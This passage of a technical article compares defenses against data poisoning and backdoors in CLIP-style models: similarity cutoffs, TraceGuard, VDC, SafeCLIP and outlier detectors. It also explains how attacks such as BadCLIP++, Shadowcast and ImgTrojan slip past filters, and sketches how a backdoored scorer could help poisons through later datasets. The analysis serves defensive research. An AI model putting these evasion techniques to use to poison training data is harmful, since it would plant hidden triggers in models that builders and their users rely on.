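| ToxicTextCLIP | Conceptual Captions | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | Conceptual Captions | 26.3% | 4.9% |
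| PoisonedEncoder | CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 3.7% |
| BadSem | COCO | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | CIRR | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | COCO | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| CBV | COCO and VQAv2 | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| TrojVLM | LLaVA-Instruct | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| BadMLLM | COCO and chest X-rays | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| TokenSwap | Flickr30k | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| C² Attack | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 5.1% |
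| Shadowcast | CC-SBU Align | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| MP-Nav | CC-SBU Align | 0.0% | 5.1% |

Average recall was 97.5 percent for the first six attacks and 8.4 percent for the other thirteen. Removing 5 percent of the pairs at random would give a recall of about 5 percent. Leaving out the three heavily poisoned sets raises the lower average only to 9.0 percent, so the limit on recall doesn't explain the gap.

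### What the captions look like

Five of the six attacks with high recall pair text about one thing with a picture of another. These include Carlini and Terzis's two attacks, Targeted Poisoning and Patch Backdoor, and MM-Poison, which Yang and colleagues tested with sheep captions on aeroplane photos. The sixth, VL-Trojan, trains a model to give an attacker-chosen response that presumably has little to do with the picture.

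ToxicTextCLIP is a harder test because its false captions are well written. Yao and colleagues replace an image's caption with fluent text about another class, and prefer text whose background details also suit that class. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. The false captions averaged 409 and the original web captions 755, so a filter for strange language would be more likely to remove the real ones. A text-only defense called ONION detected only about 3.2 percent of the poisons that carried a trigger sentence. The CLIP score caught 93.7 percent in Li and colleagues' test, because a fluent caption about the wrong subject still matches the picture poorly.

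The most useful comparison is between BadCLIP and its revision, BadCLIP++. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed BadCLIP to resist defenses that look for traces of a backdoor in the trained model or try to remove it by further training, but this does not make a false caption fit its image. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *BadCLIP++* that earlier attacks typically replace the whole caption with a fixed one such as "a photo of a banana", which a check on image-text agreement can easily catch. Their version keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target. For example, a poisoned pair might combine a beach photo containing a small black-and-white square that looks like a QR code with a caption that describes the beach but also mentions a banana. Most of the caption is still true, and recall fell from 97.7 percent for BadCLIP to 26.3 percent for BadCLIP++.

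Such an addition can change the score very little. In a different attack, *ImgTrojan* (2024), the poisoned text is the original caption preceded by a prompt meant to defeat a chatbot's safety training. Adding the prompt lowered image-text similarity by 0.028 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038. If the changes follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the pairs scored higher with the added text than without it. In the sheep and aeroplane test, by comparison, the typical poisoned pair scored about 0.10 below the typical clean one.

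Several other attacks with low recall also keep the text close to the picture. Li and colleagues describe each Shadowcast pair as plausible on its own, although together the pairs teach a model to confuse one concept with another. The filter caught none of them. CBV uses matched captions, and Concept-Guided Backdoor uses a trigger that already appears in ordinary photos. BadSem and TokenSwap train a model to misdescribe objects or the relations between them, so their text is probably wrong in one detail and right about the rest. These pairs are strictly mismatched, but such small errors have little effect on a score that mainly reflects the overall subject.

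Caption mismatch therefore explains most of the split, provided the mismatch is large, but one result doesn't fit. In a separate experiment on five attacks, Li and colleagues report that the CLIP score caught only 2 percent of BadCLIP's poisons at a clean loss of 5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent in the main test. They say the poisons in the smaller experiment kept natural captions, so the two experiments probably used different text. They do not explain the difference.

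### What a stricter cutoff might catch

These recall figures may understate what dataset builders' much stricter cutoffs would catch. A rough estimate for BadCLIP++ assumes that clean and poisoned scores follow bell curves of equal width. A recall of 26.3 percent at a clean loss of 4.9 percent then puts the curves' centers about one standard deviation apart. With 300 poisons, the results would be as follows.

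| Clean loss | Estimated recall | Poisons left of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 221 |
| 30% | 69% | 93 |
| 50% | 85% | 46 |
| 70% | 94% | 19 |

A strict cutoff could thus do much more against BadCLIP++ than the published figure suggests, and it may also work against Shadowcast. In the five-attack experiment, Shadowcast's median score was below the clean median by 0.55 times the interquartile range of the clean scores. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff that removed about 23 percent of clean pairs would remove half of Shadowcast's poisons. The 5 percent cutoff missed them because few had very low scores.

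For the other four attacks in that experiment, the poisoned and clean pairs had similar median CLIP scores. A cutoff that dropped half the clean pairs would drop roughly half the poisoned ones, which is no better than discarding pairs at random.

Builders also work with messier data than Li and colleagues, whose clean pairs come mainly from curated sets such as COCO. On a raw web crawl, a strict cutoff could remove a smaller share of well-matched poisoned pairs than of untampered pairs, as with Nightshade's altered images.

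### How much the filter weakens the attacks

Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data. The table shows how many percentage points each filter cut from the attack's success rate, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. For MM-Poison, success means that a picture of the kind the attacker chose appears in the top five search results.

| Attack | Reduction with CLIP score | Reduction with TraceGuard |
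|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MM-Poison | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| BadCLIP | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| Patch Backdoor | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 46.1 | −0.9 |

TraceGuard removed every Patch Backdoor poison, so its 37.5-point reduction is probably the whole effect of that attack in this test. The CLIP-score filter achieved the same reduction with a recall of 97.4 percent. The CLIP-score filter protected the model about as well as TraceGuard in five of the six attacks, and it did much better in the sixth, ToxicTextCLIP.

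This is also the attack mentioned earlier that kept working after a filter, TraceGuard, had found about 91 percent of its poisons. In the main comparison, the attack succeeded slightly more often after filtering. Another experiment, with one training run per condition, separated the effect of the missed poisons from that of the discarded clean pairs.

| Pairs removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
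| Poisons that TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| Everything that TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard removed in total | 94.4% |
| All poisons | 1.6% |

Losing clean pairs seems to have raised the attack's success rate by about 13 points, perhaps because the surviving poisoned pairs then made up a larger share of the training data. But the increase could be chance variation between training runs, since the success rate without any filter was 93.1 percent in the main comparison and 81.2 percent here.

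The published percentages fit a total of 900 poisons, of which TraceGuard would have missed 78 and the CLIP-score filter 57. Although the difference is only 21 poisons, the CLIP-score filter cut the attack's success roughly in half, while TraceGuard had no useful effect. The attack may need several dozen poisons, in which case the CLIP-score filter left about enough for it to work some of the time. Yao and colleagues needed a similar number, 50 to 75, for some of their backdoors. Alternatively, the two filters may have missed different poisons, some of which do more harm than others.

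Some attacks need even fewer. *ImgTrojan*, whose subtitle claims success with a single image, gives the chance that a very good filter misses at least one poison. If a filter catches each poison with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

The CLIP-score filter can also work despite low recall. It caught only 18.2 percent of PoisonedEncoder's poisons, but the attack's success fell from 100 percent to zero. With a recall of 9.1 percent, it reduced Text-Guided Backdoor's success by 47.7 points. This result is doubtful because the attack's success varied widely between training runs and the filtered model was also 14 points worse at its normal task. Against BadCLIP++ and Shadowcast, the filter reduced success by 4.6 and 0.2 points.

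### Asking a model whether the text fits

The Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its text. In principle, it can detect a wrong detail that hardly changes the CLIP score. The table compares the filters on the six attacks that the CLIP score detected well and on the other thirteen.

| Filter | Recall, six attacks | Clean loss, six attacks | Recall, thirteen attacks | Clean loss, thirteen attacks |
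|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 97.5% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 84.1% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 22.1% |
| TraceGuard | 98.3% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 5.5% |

Across all 19 attacks, VDC's average recall was 46.9 percent and its clean loss was 23.0 percent. It did best when the text mentioned something absent from the picture. It caught 89.7 percent of BadCLIP++'s poisons, more than three times as many as the CLIP score, but it also removed 31.0 percent of the clean pairs. By the rough estimate above, a CLIP-score cutoff with the same clean loss would catch about 70 percent.

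Averaged over the thirteen attacks, VDC was only slightly better than discarding pairs at random. It caught none of MP-Nav's poisons while removing 23.4 percent of the clean pairs. Against Targeted Poisoning, whose captions are plainly false, VDC caught 32 percent of the poisons and removed 31 percent of the clean pairs, while the CLIP score caught every poison and removed fewer than 5 percent of the clean pairs. A more elaborate check of individual pairs is therefore not always better than cosine similarity, and it may still find nothing wrong if an attacker has made each pair plausible.

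### Looking for patterns across pairs

TraceGuard compares pairs with one another. Li and colleagues reason that a small set of poisoned pairs can change a model only if many of them push it in the same direction. Each pair may look harmless, but the set should contain a pattern, such as an unusual phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures.

One of its six measurements checks whether a caption resembles the captions of similar pictures. For pair $i$, TraceGuard finds the ten pairs whose images are closest to image $x_i$. With $N(i)$ for those neighbors and $g$ for the text encoder, it computes

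$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\cos\big(g(y_i),\,g(y_j)\big)$$

For the deer photo with the truck caption, the neighbors would mostly be other deer photos with captions about deer, so $S(i)$ would be low. The reverse calculation starts from similar captions and compares their images. Two more measurements cover other differences between the neighbors of a pair's image and those of its text. Of the last two, one measures how common a pair's most widespread phrase is in the whole training set, and the other tests whether deleting a phrase makes the caption more like those of similar pictures, as deleting the banana phrase from the beach caption probably would.

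TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10 percent. It picks one ranking and decides how much of its top to treat as suspicious. For a top share $p$, let $c(p)$ be the average count inside that share minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard tries shares from 1 to 70 percent and chooses the one with the largest value of

$$p\,\big(c(p)-2\big)$$

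considering only shares for which $c(p)$ is at least 1. In an invented example, the top 5 percent has a contrast of 3.16 and the top 10 percent a contrast of 2.33. The values are then 0.058 and 0.033, so TraceGuard starts with the top 5 percent. It then looks for rare phrases or sharp drops in the measurements that mark out a better set, and removes the set that differs most clearly from the rest.

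The share of pairs TraceGuard removes depends on the data. When BadCLIP++ poisons made up 20 percent of a training set, TraceGuard removed 20.07 percent of the pairs, including every poison, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2 to 4.0 percent. Removing a fixed 5 percent from the same ranking left the success rate at 97.6 percent. Across all 19 attacks, TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4 percent and never fell below 90 percent, and its clean loss averaged 5.4 percent.

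In a test with three training runs, BadCLIP++ succeeded 4.2 percent of the time after TraceGuard's filtering and 88.8 percent after the team removed the same number of pairs at random, so the gain did not come merely from training on less data. After TraceGuard's filtering, performance on normal tasks fell by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. It fell as much or more when the team removed only the poisoned pairs, so TraceGuard's mistakes on clean pairs were not the main cause.

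### Where TraceGuard fails

Large web datasets would probably contain poisons at far lower rates than these tests used. Li and colleagues built new BadCLIP++ training sets with different amounts of poison, including four poisoned at rates below 5 percent. TraceGuard removed 10 percent of the pairs from each of those four sets but found none of the poisons. In the main comparison, it had found every BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3 percent, so success at low rates appears to depend on what else is in the data.

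TraceGuard's high average recall comes from tests that used one encoder and one attack at a time. Its recall for BadCLIP++ dropped from 100 to 1 percent when the team used ViT-B/16 as the CLIP model instead of ViT-B/32. When the team mixed poisons from four attacks in one training set, TraceGuard found at least 90 percent of those from three attacks but almost none of those from BadCLIP++.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can try to hide the pattern. Changing only the wording of BadCLIP++ left recall at 100 percent. Changing the images as well reduced recall to 1 percent in some versions, but even without a filter, those versions succeeded only 8 to 9 percent of the time, down from 87.4 percent. This supports the idea that the poisons need the pattern to work, but Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. With two alternative wordings, recall dropped from 100 to 12.7 percent, and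 the attack's average success after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. Without filtering, the reworded attack was on average at least as strong as the original, though its results varied widely between training runs.

TraceGuard also removes pairs from poison-free datasets. It discarded 5 to 10 percent of those from a single source and 20 percent of one that mixed four sources equally. In the mixed set, it removed 41.4 percent of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 5.7 percent of those from COCO's validation set. A builder who already drops 70 percent of a crawl could accept the loss, but the uneven removal would change the makeup of the dataset.

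Computing time is another obstacle at web scale. For the largest training set, with 591,753 examples, encoding the data and computing the first scores took 79 to 107 minutes, and choosing what to remove took about two more hours. At the speed LAION reported for ViT-B/32, one GPU could encode that many pairs in under six minutes.

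## When the scoring model may itself be poisoned

TraceGuard and a plain similarity cutoff both take their vectors from a CLIP model and assume that the model has not learned the attacker's false association. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) lists the need for a clean model as a drawback of the cutoff that worked on Flickr and PASCAL captions. CLIP models learn from pairs collected on the web, which are the pairs the filter is supposed to clean.

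### How a false caption gets a good score

For pair $j$ in a training batch, let $p_j$ be the weight that the loss formula gives to the image's own caption, as a share of the weight of all captions in the batch. Let $q_j$ be the same share for the caption and its own image. A small change in the pair's similarity then changes the loss by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{jj}}=-\frac{1}{2NT}\big[(1-p_j)+(1-q_j)\big]$$

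Both shares are below 1, so this is always negative, and training raises the similarity of every training pair. The formula doesn't depend on whether the caption is true. The increase is weak for a pair that already matches well, with both shares near 1, and strongest for a pair that matches badly, such as the deer photo with the truck caption.

Early in training, poisoned pairs still have lower similarity scores than clean ones, but this gap can close quickly. When 0.01 percent of the data was poisoned, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman could no longer separate poisoned from clean pairs by similarity after one ordinary training pass through the data. A cutoff based on such a model's scores will keep poisoned pairs.

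*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. It ranks training pairs by their average loss over the first ten passes through the data, a rough measure of how poorly each image and caption match according to the model being trained. In an attack on a single image, a random poisoned pair had a lower loss than a random clean pair 55 percent of the time, so this measure barely distinguished false captions from true ones.

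The risk of using a poisoned scorer depends on the data it was trained on. A victim model that filters its own training data has certainly been exposed to the poisons. A public CLIP model that someone else trained years earlier has been exposed only to what was online at the time. A model trained on an earlier filtered collection may have learned from poisons that the earlier filter missed.

### SafeCLIP

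SafeCLIP, the method that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman propose, lets the victim model choose its own training pairs but delays the point at which it learns to match images with captions. It works as follows:

1. For five passes, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Deer photos move toward other deer photos, and truck captions toward other truck captions.
2. The model trains on the pairs once, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as deer photos and deer captions, but hardly affects a few odd pairs.
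3. The software computes every pair's cosine similarity and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results (a Gaussian mixture).
4. A pair enters the "safe" set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9. The rest of the data is "risky".
5. Normal CLIP training begins on the safe set. The risky images and captions remain in use, but only separately. After each pass, the software rescores the data and enlarges the safe set by 1 percent of the total.

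The probability in step 4 is

$$P_i=\frac{w_H\,\phi_H(s_i)}{w_H\,\phi_H(s_i)+w_L\,\phi_L(s_i)}$$

where $\phi_H(s_i)$ and $\phi_L(s_i)$ are the heights of the higher-scoring and lower-scoring curves at the pair's similarity, and $w_H$ and $w_L$ are the shares of the data that the curves represent. The lower curve does not represent the poisons, which made up only 0.05 percent of the data. It must consist almost entirely of clean pairs that the model has not yet learned to match. SafeCLIP therefore starts from the pairs that are easiest to learn and assumes that poisons are not among them.

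An attack on one image repeats that image many times, and the copies could form a tight group of their own. To guard against this, SafeCLIP's first step trains each item to resemble its nearest neighbor in a random pool, instead of just an altered copy of itself. Without nearest-neighbor training, attacks on single images succeeded 12.5 to 25 percent of the time, compared with zero for the full method.

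The required probability controls how much data the model starts with. The table gives results for a million web pairs from Conceptual Captions. The last column is calculated from the other figures and assumes 500 poisoned pairs, 0.05 percent of the total.

| Required probability | Data in the safe set | Poison in the safe set | Poisoned pairs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 0.4 |
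| 0.70 | 29.0% | 0.00313% | 9 |
| 0.50 | 45.2% | 0.00625% | 28 |

The published figure implies that 0.4 of a poisoned pair remained in the safe set, so it is presumably an average over several attacks, most of which left no poison there. At a required probability of 0.7, the safe set contains about 30 percent of the pairs, the same share that DataComp's main filter keeps, and the implied recall is about 98 percent.

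The low-rate pass is delicate. In another experiment, the team varied the number of passes before the first selection.

| Separate passes | Joint passes at the low rate | Share of poisoned pairs that entered the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |

The percentages in the last column make sense as the share of poisoned pairs that entered the safe set, which is how the paper's text describes them. The column is labeled as the poison rate in the safe set, but that cannot be right, because even all 500 poisons would make up only 0.44 percent of a safe set of 114,000 pairs. On the first reading, a second joint pass raised the number of poisons in the safe set from less than one to about 34 of 500, even at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

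Without a joint pass, the safe set contained 12.28 percent of the poisons, about as many as a random selection of 11.4 percent of the data would have contained. This is expected because the similarity between an image and a caption means little until the two encoders have trained together. The model has to learn enough to recognize a bad match but not so much that it learns the poisons, and one slow pass happened to achieve this.

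In the team's main tests, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single images from 93.75 percent to zero with both one million and three million training pairs. The model's average accuracy on other tasks stayed about the same. The team acknowledges that when 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned, SafeCLIP could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from clean ones.

The method also suits small datasets better than web-scale ones. The team trained for 48 passes over the data, which gave the safe set time to grow. DataComp's largest training runs go through the unfiltered pool only once, so five warm-up passes would take several times as much compute as the training itself.

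### Giving images new captions

RoCLIP, the same team's earlier method, replaces suspicious captions instead of removing pairs. In some training passes, it pairs each image with the most similar caption from a changing pool of random captions. In the others, it uses the image's own caption. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested it on a dataset containing 15 copies of a deer photo with truck captions. Most clean images received a new caption from the same category as the original, while the deer images mostly received captions unrelated to trucks.

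RoCLIP still uses the model being trained to choose the caption. Once the model has learned to associate the deer with trucks, the nearest caption in the pool may well be about a truck, and RoCLIP will then reinforce the attack. The later SafeCLIP paper reports that training RoCLIP for longer significantly increases attack success, which is consistent with this explanation.

OTCCLIP, from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, also gives images new captions but compares them in more detail. Instead of using one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption, it compares the parts of the image with the individual words (or pieces of words). If $c_{uv}$ is the mismatch between part $u$ and word $v$, it looks for the assignment $A$ with the lowest total cost:

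$$M=\min_{A}\sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\,c_{uv}$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is the amount of part $u$ that goes to word $v$, and the amounts must use up all of the parts and all of the words. (The actual method adds a smoothing term to speed up the calculation.) Each image gets the lowest-cost caption from a pool of 10,000.

The detailed comparison seems to help. When the researchers replaced it with ordinary CLIP similarity, the success rate of attacks on single images rose from zero to 12.5 percent. But the detailed comparison takes more computation, and it relies on vectors from the same partly trained model.

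### Retests of the training-time defenses

The published results for these methods disagree. The table shows how often attacks on single images succeeded in tests on Conceptual Captions.

| Test | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP paper | 93.75% | 12.5% | – | – |
| SafeCLIP paper | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | – |
| OTCCLIP paper | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

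Each new method does best, or ties for best, in the paper that introduced it. Some of the differences between the papers' results may come from the number of poisons. Zhang and colleagues give two different poisoning rates for their attacks on single images, 0.05 and 0.5 percent, and SafeCLIP's developers say their method struggles at the higher rate.

Huang and colleagues used a lower poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, or about 230 of their 2.3 million pairs, but they aimed all the poisons at a single image. The SafeCLIP team attacked 16 images, so if it divided 500 poisons equally among them, each image had only about 31. The 230 near-identical pictures are much more likely to form the tight cluster that SafeCLIP is designed to prevent. The 100 percent figures also come from one target image, so each could only have been zero or 100.

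SafeCLIP also did badly in a broader retest. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 64.4 percentage points but raised that of Patch Backdoor by 75 points. It lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by more than 50 points in four of the six attacks tested. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed in the SafeCLIP paper, so the retest probably used training conditions that didn't suit the method. But a defense this sensitive to the training setup is hard to rely on when the attack is unknown.

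### Finding poisons with a poisoned model

Huang and colleagues first train a model on the untrusted data, including the poisoned pairs, and then use what the model has learned to find those pairs.

Their method ignores the similarity between an image and its caption. It looks at how isolated the image's vector is among a random sample of other vectors. Poisoned images with the same trigger end up close together and far from everything else. But if only 0.01 percent of the data is poisoned, a sample that contains one poisoned image will usually contain no others. For a sample of 1,024, the chance that the remaining 1,023 are all clean is

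$$0.9999^{1023}\approx 90\%$$

The poisoned image's nearest neighbors in the sample are then clean and unusually far away. One version of the detector measures this with

$$\text{SLOF}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(i)}\frac{d_k(i)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$th nearest neighbor. The team used $k=16$. A value well above 1 means that the image is more isolated than its neighbors are.

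With a ResNet-50 image encoder, a random poisoned pair ranked as more suspicious than a random clean pair 99.86 percent of the time for the checkerboard patch and 99.96 percent for an attack on a single image. The researchers then used a refined version of this measure to remove the most suspicious 10 percent of the data, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The success rate of both attacks fell from 100 percent to zero. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than a point, from 17.0 to 16.2 percent in the patch experiment.

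So a model can be useless for a similarity cutoff and still be good at revealing the poisons it has learned. But with the newer ViT-B/16 encoder, the same ranking was right only 71 percent of the time for a backdoor with accurate captions. The search for outliers took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but it followed about 100 GPU-hours of training, and the cleaned data then required another training run. Training a model just to inspect a pool of billions of pairs would take a great deal of computation.

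Li and colleagues also tested a baseline called Detect-CLIP, which appears to be this detector. It found only 4.8 percent of the Patch Backdoor poisons at a clean loss of 4.95 percent, no better than random removal. The two results are hard to reconcile. If the retest used a model that had not learned the trigger, the poisoned images would not be expected to be isolated, which might explain the failure.

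### Where public scorers come from

Most dataset builders avoid scoring pairs with the victim model, which may itself be poisoned, by using a scorer that someone else trained earlier. Many of these scorers, and the datasets filtered with them, trace back to OpenAI's CLIP. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Filtering Networks* that builders used CLIP to filter most large public image-text datasets, and their own best scorer also starts from it.

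| Scorer | Training data | Datasets it helped to filter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million pairs, unpublished | LAION-400M, English part of LAION-5B, DataComp-1B |
| Fang and colleagues' best scorer | OpenAI's model, trained further on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions and on three smaller datasets | DFN-2B, DFN-5B |
| Fang and colleagues' public-data scorer | CC3M, CC12M and 15 million stock images | Test versions of DataComp's pools |

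(CC3M is another name for the three-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions.)

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot search it for poisons. A backdoor in this one model could have affected the filtering of every dataset in the first two rows. There is no evidence of one, and a deliberate attack of this kind is less likely because Carlini and Terzis described theirs only after OpenAI had released CLIP.

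A backdoor in the scorer would affect those datasets only by letting through matching poisons that someone had also put on the web. Models trained on LAION start with new weights, so they would inherit the backdoor only if the data contained enough of those poisons. Fang and colleagues' best scorer could inherit a backdoor more directly, because it started from OpenAI's weights.

Further training on good data may or may not remove an inherited backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, *CleanCLIP*, a repair method that trains a poisoned model further on clean data, cut the success rate of one backdoor, the C² Attack, by 91.8 percentage points, but cut BadCLIP's by only 10.3. Fang and colleagues were trying to improve data quality, so they had no reason to test for a backdoor.

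Anyone can download models trained on LAION for free and use them to filter the next dataset. CLIP's accidental bias toward printed words already seems to have grown as models filter the data that later models train on, but that bias affects a large share of the data, far more than an attacker's few poisoned pairs would.

### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues found a possible example of a backdoor that nobody planted. Among the most isolated images in their copy of CC3M, they noticed a group of similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." There were 798 of them, roughly 0.03 percent of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor needed only 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of similar size.

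The researchers suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger. To check, they searched for as small a pattern as possible that would make a model match any image with the cake caption. They tested their own model, trained on CC3M, and a public one that OpenCLIP, an open-source project, trained on the larger CC12M. When they added the resulting patterns to ImageNet pictures, their own model chose the cake caption 92.38 percent of the time and the OpenCLIP model chose it 98.92 percent of the time.

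A search like this can produce a pattern that fools a model even without a backdoor, so for comparison the team repeated the search twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark". Those patterns worked 45.37 and 13.09 percent of the time.

The comparison supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it. The search for the cake pattern started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random pixels, which may explain some of the difference in success. Starting a shark search from a shark photo would have been a fairer test.

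The cake captions fit their pictures, so a similarity cutoff would be unlikely to remove these pairs, whichever scorer a builder used. If the backdoor is real, it came from repetition, and removing near-duplicate images would be a better defense than checking captions.

The finding gives dataset builders a reason to be careful about which data they call clean. Fang and colleagues trained their public-data scorer partly on CC3M and CC12M. *CleanCLIP* (2023) assumes that its January 2022 copy of CC3M is clean, though it acknowledges that poisoning such datasets is practical. Huang and colleagues also found placeholder images in CC3M that said only that the image was no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

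### Scorers trained on noisy data

Fang and colleagues studied how a scorer's training data affects its ability to filter. They trained CLIP models on sets of 10 million pairs, starting with pairs from CC12M alone and then replacing more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. They used each model to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on what was left.

The scoring models' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually as the amount of unfiltered training data grew. But their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as even a small part of the training set was unfiltered, and the datasets they selected were only slightly better than unfiltered data. More generally, ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to filtering ability. One model with 30 percent lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP was just as good a filter.

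The researchers call these training sets "poisoned" because they are noisy, not because anyone added malicious pairs. Noise makes a scorer less accurate on all pairs, so a builder would notice that the filtered dataset was no better than the raw one. A backdoor changes only the scores of pairs that contain its trigger, so the builder would probably miss it with the same quality check.

The experiment is still relevant to security because it suggests that a scorer trained on a loosely filtered crawl will be worse at recognizing false captions in general, even without an attacker. However, Fang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the resulting models, not how many false captions each scorer let through.

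### Carrying a backdoor into the next dataset

Suppose an attacker wants models to label any image containing a small patch as a banana, and posts 3,000 photos of other things online, each with the patch and a caption about bananas. A model builder filters the data with an unpoisoned scoring model that catches 89 percent of them, the recall for mismatched captions in the Nightshade test. The other 330 reach training, about as many as Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor that worked half the time.

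If the attack succeeds and another builder uses the resulting model as a scorer, the model may give a high score to a banana caption paired with a dog photo that contains the patch. Most of the attacker's 3,000 pairs could then pass the second filter. To get 300 poisons through, the attacker would need about 2,700 pairs in the first pool but only slightly more than 300 in the second.

Accurate captions might make the first stage, planting the backdoor in the scorer, easier. One of Huang and colleagues' attacks added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas. These roughly 1,600 pairs made up 0.07 percent of the data. The backdoor worked 95 percent of the time with the ResNet-50 encoder, but only 19 percent with ViT-B/16. Even with a clean scorer, a similarity cutoff is unlikely to remove such pairs, because their captions match their images. Once a scorer had learned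 the backdoor from them, the attacker could switch to false captions for the next pool.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a scorer on a poisoned pool, filters a new pool with it and counts the poisoned pairs that pass. *AI Integrity* (2026) raises a similar concern, that AI models writing training data for their successors could pass on hidden loyalties, but this is also a warning rather than an experimental result.

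The backdoor experiments test whether a poisoned model prefers the attacker's label to all the others, not whether it scores the pair above a cutoff. A dog photo with the attacker's patch could be closer to "banana" than to any other label and still have a cosine of only 0.20, which would fail LAION's cutoff. The SafeCLIP paper shows that one pass of ordinary training can raise poisoned pairs' scores to normal levels, but the model had trained on those pairs. New pairs with the same trigger might score lower.

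A small version of the missing experiment would be feasible, since Huang and colleagues estimate that training one model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours. A researcher could train one scorer on clean data and another on poisoned data, filter the same new pool with each, and compare their recall at the same clean loss.

### Does the attacker have to strike twice?

A poisoned scorer helps an attacker only if the new poisons use the association planted in the scorer. A scorer with the banana backdoor should still give the deer photo with the truck caption a low score, since Carlini and Terzis found that their poisoned models performed normally on other images. Most attackers would therefore have to discover the trigger to benefit from a backdoor that somebody else planted.

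An attack on a single image carries over even less. If the scoring model has learned to match one particular photo with basketball captions, copies of that photo with such captions may pass the next filter, but other mismatched pairs would be little more likely to pass.

Having to plant the same association twice is less of an obstacle for an attacker who plans ahead. LAION and DataComp both took their pairs from Common Crawl, and a web page that stays online can end up in several crawls. The same planted pairs could therefore reach the scorer's training data and, years later, the pool it filters, without further work by the attacker. The attacker would have more difficulty guessing which model a future dataset builder will choose as a scorer and getting enough poisoned pairs past the first filter.

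The first attack also has to succeed without help from a poisoned scorer. An attacker who manages that has already backdoored one model, which may have been the goal. A poisoned scorer is dangerous mainly because one successful attack could make later ones easier on every dataset that uses the same scorer.

### Choosing a safer scorer

The weights of OpenAI's CLIP have not changed since 2021, so nothing an attacker has put online since then can have affected them. Replacing it with a model trained on a recent crawl gives attackers a new opportunity to poison the scorer. But attackers have had years to study the old model and can test their captions against it.

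A scorer trained on different data would reduce the dependence on OpenAI's data without necessarily lowering quality. Fang and colleagues compared their scorer, trained on public data, with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on two of DataComp's pools.

| Pool | Scorer | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | OpenAI's CLIP | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| 128 million | Public-data scorer | 30.7% | 34.9% |
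| 1.28 billion | OpenAI's CLIP | 57.8% | 52.7% |
| 1.28 billion | Public-data scorer | 59.1% | 53.2% |

The public-data scorer was slightly better in every comparison. Starting from OpenAI's weights helped the more heavily tuned scorers, but only by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.2 points on average in the 1.28-billion pool. A builder avoiding any connection to OpenAI's unpublished data would therefore lose little performance.

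A builder could also require each pair to pass two independently trained scorers. An attacker would then have to poison both with the same association, or write captions that fit their images well enough to pass without poisoning either. The attacker could still do the latter, since a caption that nearly fits its image is likely to score well with any CLIP model. Using two cutoffs would also remove more clean pairs, unless the builder loosened both.

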